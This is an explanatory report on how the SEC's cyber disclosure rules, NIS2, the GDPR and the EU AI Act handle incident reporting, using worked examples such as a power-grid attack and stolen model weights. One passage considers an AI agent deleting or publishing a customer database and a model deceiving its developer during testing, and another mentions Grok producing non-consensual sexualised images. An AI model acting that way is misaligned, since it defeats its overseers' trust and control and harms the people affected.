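### The 2026 review of disclosure rules

The petition now has a more sympathetic audience in Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in 2025 and wants to reduce the amount of immaterial information companies disclose. In January 2026 he began a review of Regulation S-K, which contains most of the SEC's disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* asked for comments by 13 April.

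Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, but its definition of a cybersecurity incident is in Regulation S-K, so the review could change what the item covers without repealing it. If the SEC won't repeal the cyber rules, SIFMA wants it to narrow the definition to incidents that do actual harm and cause, or are likely to cause, material disruption. The existing federal reporting rule for banks uses a similar test.

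In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (July 2026), Atkins discussed a different idea, which would let companies omit immaterial information that Regulation S-K would otherwise require. He did not mention Item 1.05, and the idea would make little difference to it because the item already covers only material incidents.

### Stolen weights and misbehaving models

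The theft of model weights in Example B fits the current definition, because an intruder has broken into the developer's systems and copied confidential information. If the developer files reports with the SEC, it must decide whether the theft is material. In an example the SEC gives, a company whose intellectual property is stolen may foresee harm from the thief selling it on, and so can judge the theft material before any harm occurs. The theft would very likely be material for a company that earns most of its money from the stolen model, but it might not be for a large company with many other products. Under SIFMA's narrower definition, even a company that depends on the model might have nothing to report, since copying a file need not disrupt anything.

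A model that misbehaves without a break-in is harder to classify. An AI agent that mistakenly deleted or published its company's customer database could cause a cybersecurity incident, because accidents can count as unauthorised. But if a chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, or a model deceived its developer during testing, the company's systems and data could remain secure, in which case Item 1.05 would not apply, however important the event was to investors. The company could disclose the event voluntarily under Item 8.01, and might have to discuss it in its regular reports.

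## NIS2: reports in stages to national authorities

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) requires a series of reports, starting with a very short one, so that the national authority or CSIRT can help the victim while help is still useful.

Because NIS2 is a directive, each of the EU's 27 member states has to write it into national law. States can set stricter rules but not weaker ones.

### Who has to report

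The directive lists the sectors it covers in two annexes. The first includes energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure, and the second includes food, chemicals, waste and postal services. Organisations in these sectors usually have to report if they are at least medium-sized, which in EU law means roughly 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. Some, such as telecoms operators and a country's only provider of an essential service, have to report whatever their size.

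Broadly, large organisations in the first annex are "essential entities" and the others are "important entities". Both must file the same reports, but authorities can inspect essential entities at any time and act against important ones only after some sign of a violation. Banks and most other financial firms report under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), because NIS2's reporting rules do not apply where sector rules are at least as demanding.

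The electricity distributor in Example A belongs to the first annex and is almost certainly large enough to be essential.

### What makes an incident significant

An incident is significant if it has caused, or is "capable of" causing, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation or considerable damage to other people. CISA's proposed test is narrower because it requires actual harm.

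Mandatory reporting still requires an incident, meaning an event that compromises data or services. If an intruder has taken control of a hospital's network but hasn't yet disrupted anything, the hospital probably has to report. If its defences blocked the intruder, the event was a near miss, which the hospital may report voluntarily. A voluntary report can't create new obligations for the organisation that sends it.

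Words like "severe" and "considerable" leave a lot of room for argument. For some digital businesses, the European Union has added more precise tests in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. It binds cloud providers, data centres, domain name services, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and a few similar firms. An incident at one of these firms is significant if, for example:

- it causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of the firm's annual turnover, whichever is lower
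- it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes
- it leads, or could lead, to the theft of the firm's trade secrets

A domain name company with a turnover of €4 million would reach the financial threshold with a loss of €200,000. Two or more incidents within six months that have the same apparent cause count as one significant incident if their combined cost passes the threshold. A firm with a turnover of €100 million that lost €200,000 in each of three such incidents would have to report them together.

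The distributor in Example A can't rely on these numbers. It has to apply the general test and any thresholds its own country has set, but a power cut to 40,000 homes is very likely severe enough.

### The three reports

The reporting period starts when the organisation becomes aware of the significant incident. Under the implementing regulation, a firm is aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty". It has to make that assessment promptly, even if the first hint comes from a customer or a journalist.

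| Report | Deadline | Main contents | Due in Example A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries could be affected | Tuesday 10:00 |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Updates, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available technical traces of the attack | Thursday 10:00 |
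| Final report | One month after sending the notification | A detailed description, the likely cause, the measures taken and any effects abroad | One month after the notification |

On Tuesday the distributor would need to say little more than that it suspects a criminal attack and whether the disruption could reach a neighbouring country. By Thursday it would have to give its first assessment of the damage. Its CIRCIA report would be due at the same time, so its staff could prepare the two together.

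The ransom payment two hours later doesn't start another reporting deadline, because Article 23 doesn't require a separate report for ransoms. The decision on Friday that the incident is material doesn't affect the deadlines either.

The authority can ask for updates before the final report. If the distributor is still rebuilding its servers when that report is due, it sends a progress report, then the final report within one month of finishing its response. It may also have to tell customers about the incident if it is likely to harm their service.

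### Help from the CSIRT

The CSIRT or authority must reply without undue delay, if possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. If the distributor sends its warning at the last moment, it should hear back by Wednesday at 10:00. The reply must include initial feedback and, if the distributor asks, advice on limiting the damage. The CSIRT must also give further technical support on request and explain how to report a suspected crime to the police.

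This gives a victim a practical reason to report early, though the legal protection is weaker than under CIRCIA. Under NIS2, the "mere act of notification" can't increase an organisation's liability, but Article 23 doesn't stop a regulator from using what the report contains. Authorities can also order an audit of an essential entity because it has had a significant incident. A company that neglected its security may therefore hesitate to ask for help.

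### Reports across borders

Most organisations report in the country where they are established. Telecoms operators report where they provide services. Cloud providers and several other kinds of digital firm report in one country, usually the one where they make their main cybersecurity decisions.

If an incident affects other member states, the authorities must tell those states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while protecting the company's confidential information. Each country also sends ENISA anonymised figures every three months.

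This exchange does not seem to work well enough yet. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's response to major incidents.

### Penalties

Unlike CIRCIA, NIS2 provides for large fines. For essential entities, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 percent of the group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 percent. If the distributor belonged to a group with a turnover of €2 billion, its country would have to allow a maximum fine of at least €40 million.

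Under the directive, failure to report a significant incident is always a serious violation. If an essential entity ignores an order and then misses a further deadline, authorities can have its operating licence suspended or ask a court to temporarily bar its chief executive from management.

### Late national laws

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 states, including France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, because they had not notified it that they had finished. Such a warning is the last step before the Commission can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice. Germany's law took effect in December 2025.

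A country can't enforce a directive against a company until it has passed its own law implementing the directive. If the distributor were based in a country that hadn't yet done so, it might have to report only under older national rules, which generally follow the first NIS Directive of 2016.

It is also hard to judge how many incidents the new laws reveal. ENISA must share its findings on the notifications with national authorities and CSIRTs every six months, but Article 23 doesn't require it to publish a count.

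### Common templates

Countries have used different forms for the same report. On 26 May 2026 a group of national authorities, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common templates, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The Commission plans to make them mandatory for all member states.

A company could then prepare one set of answers, but it might still have to enter them on several websites. A group with subsidiaries in several countries would face this problem, as would any company whose incident falls under several laws. Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* (2026), a law firm's analysis, illustrates it with a cloud provider that has to notify every country affected, but this is a poor example because the directive assigns a cloud provider to one country.

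The EDPB adopted a separate template for GDPR breach notices in June 2026 and put it out for consultation. National data protection authorities don't have to use it. Ropes & Gray warn that it has fields for more information than the GDPR requires, which could add work during the first 72 hours.

### The proposed single portal

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a more ambitious change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. ENISA would build one portal for reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and some other laws. The portal would pass each report to the authorities entitled to it.

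The European Commission's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presentation to member states, describes the portal as a conduit that would preserve direct contact between companies and national authorities. ENISA would have 18 months from the regulation's entry into force to build it. If the portal proved unreliable or insecure, the Commission could delay mandatory use until 24 months after entry into force.

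The portal would cost about €6 million to develop, plus €500,000 for each law added later. The Commission estimates that a national platform for two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million, and more if it were complex. That is roughly €4 million to €40 million for 27 countries, so the portal might not be cheaper to build. It would probably be cheaper to run, because it would need eight staff in total instead of two to four in every country.

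France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) opposes the plan for three main reasons:

- Victims trust their national CSIRTs, and reporting is part of how they get help from them.
- Most organisations work in only one or a few countries, so an EU portal would complicate reporting without benefiting them.
- A central store of information about weaknesses across Europe would attract attackers, and a failure of the portal could stop reports everywhere.

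The six countries would prefer an ENISA website that explains the rules and links to the right national form, without receiving any reports itself.

The Commission can partly answer the security concern, because the portal could work without storing reports centrally, but the risk of an outage would remain. Even companies that work in one country could benefit from the portal, since a local hospital may have to report one attack under both NIS2 and the GDPR. But national portals could solve that problem too, and the six countries support merging national reporting points where feasible.

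*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls on the Commission to extend the portal to the AI Act, with one template and better aligned deadlines. The association also wants ENISA to build on the platform it already runs for the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, that act has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, as Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026) describes.

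The portal is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, had expected to agree its position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time to assess the whole package, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and can now negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Under the Commission's timetable, if the regulation entered into force in July 2027, the portal would become compulsory in January 2029 at the earliest.

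### A longer GDPR deadline

The same package would extend the deadline for notifying a data protection authority from 72 to 96 hours. Conventus Law explains that it would also limit these notices to breaches that pose a high risk to people.

The extra day would give companies more time to investigate, but it would also separate two deadlines that now match. After an attack discovered on Monday at 10:00, the NIS2 notification would be due on Thursday and the GDPR notice on Friday.

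The higher threshold matters more because authorities might never hear of some breaches they can act on today. An authority can now learn of a breach that the company considers only moderately risky, disagree, and order the company to tell the people affected. Kesari found that American notification laws seem to work better when a regulator is involved, which is a reason for caution, although those laws differ from the GDPR.

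### How the EU's AI rules compare

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 generally requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights.

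Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but when it starts in practice depends on the rules for high-risk systems. A separate law adopted in June set new fixed dates for these rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. The Commission had proposed December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

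Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

In Example B, Article 73 requires no report, because the theft of the model weights hasn't harmed anyone. A developer that had signed the code would have to report within 5 days, because the code treats stolen weights as a cybersecurity breach. Under NIS2, if the developer counted as a cloud provider, it would probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours, because the weights are almost certainly a trade secret.

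*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. The researchers criticise AI laws for mostly waiting for confirmed harm, which a developer may never see after a theft. They also object that these laws judge incidents one at a time. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, and the harm is much clearer when the images are counted together. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to count incidents with the same root cause together. The researchers tested only ten cases and classified them themselves, so the results show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

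Other countries often rely on reporting systems they already have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which excludes the US and China, identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Eight of them use channels built for reporting other problems, such as cyberattacks or financial crime. Only six set a definite deadline, and two of those deadlines are six-hour limits in guidelines from India's cyber response team. Using an existing channel saves time, but the old reporting criteria usually still apply, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious payment may never be reported.
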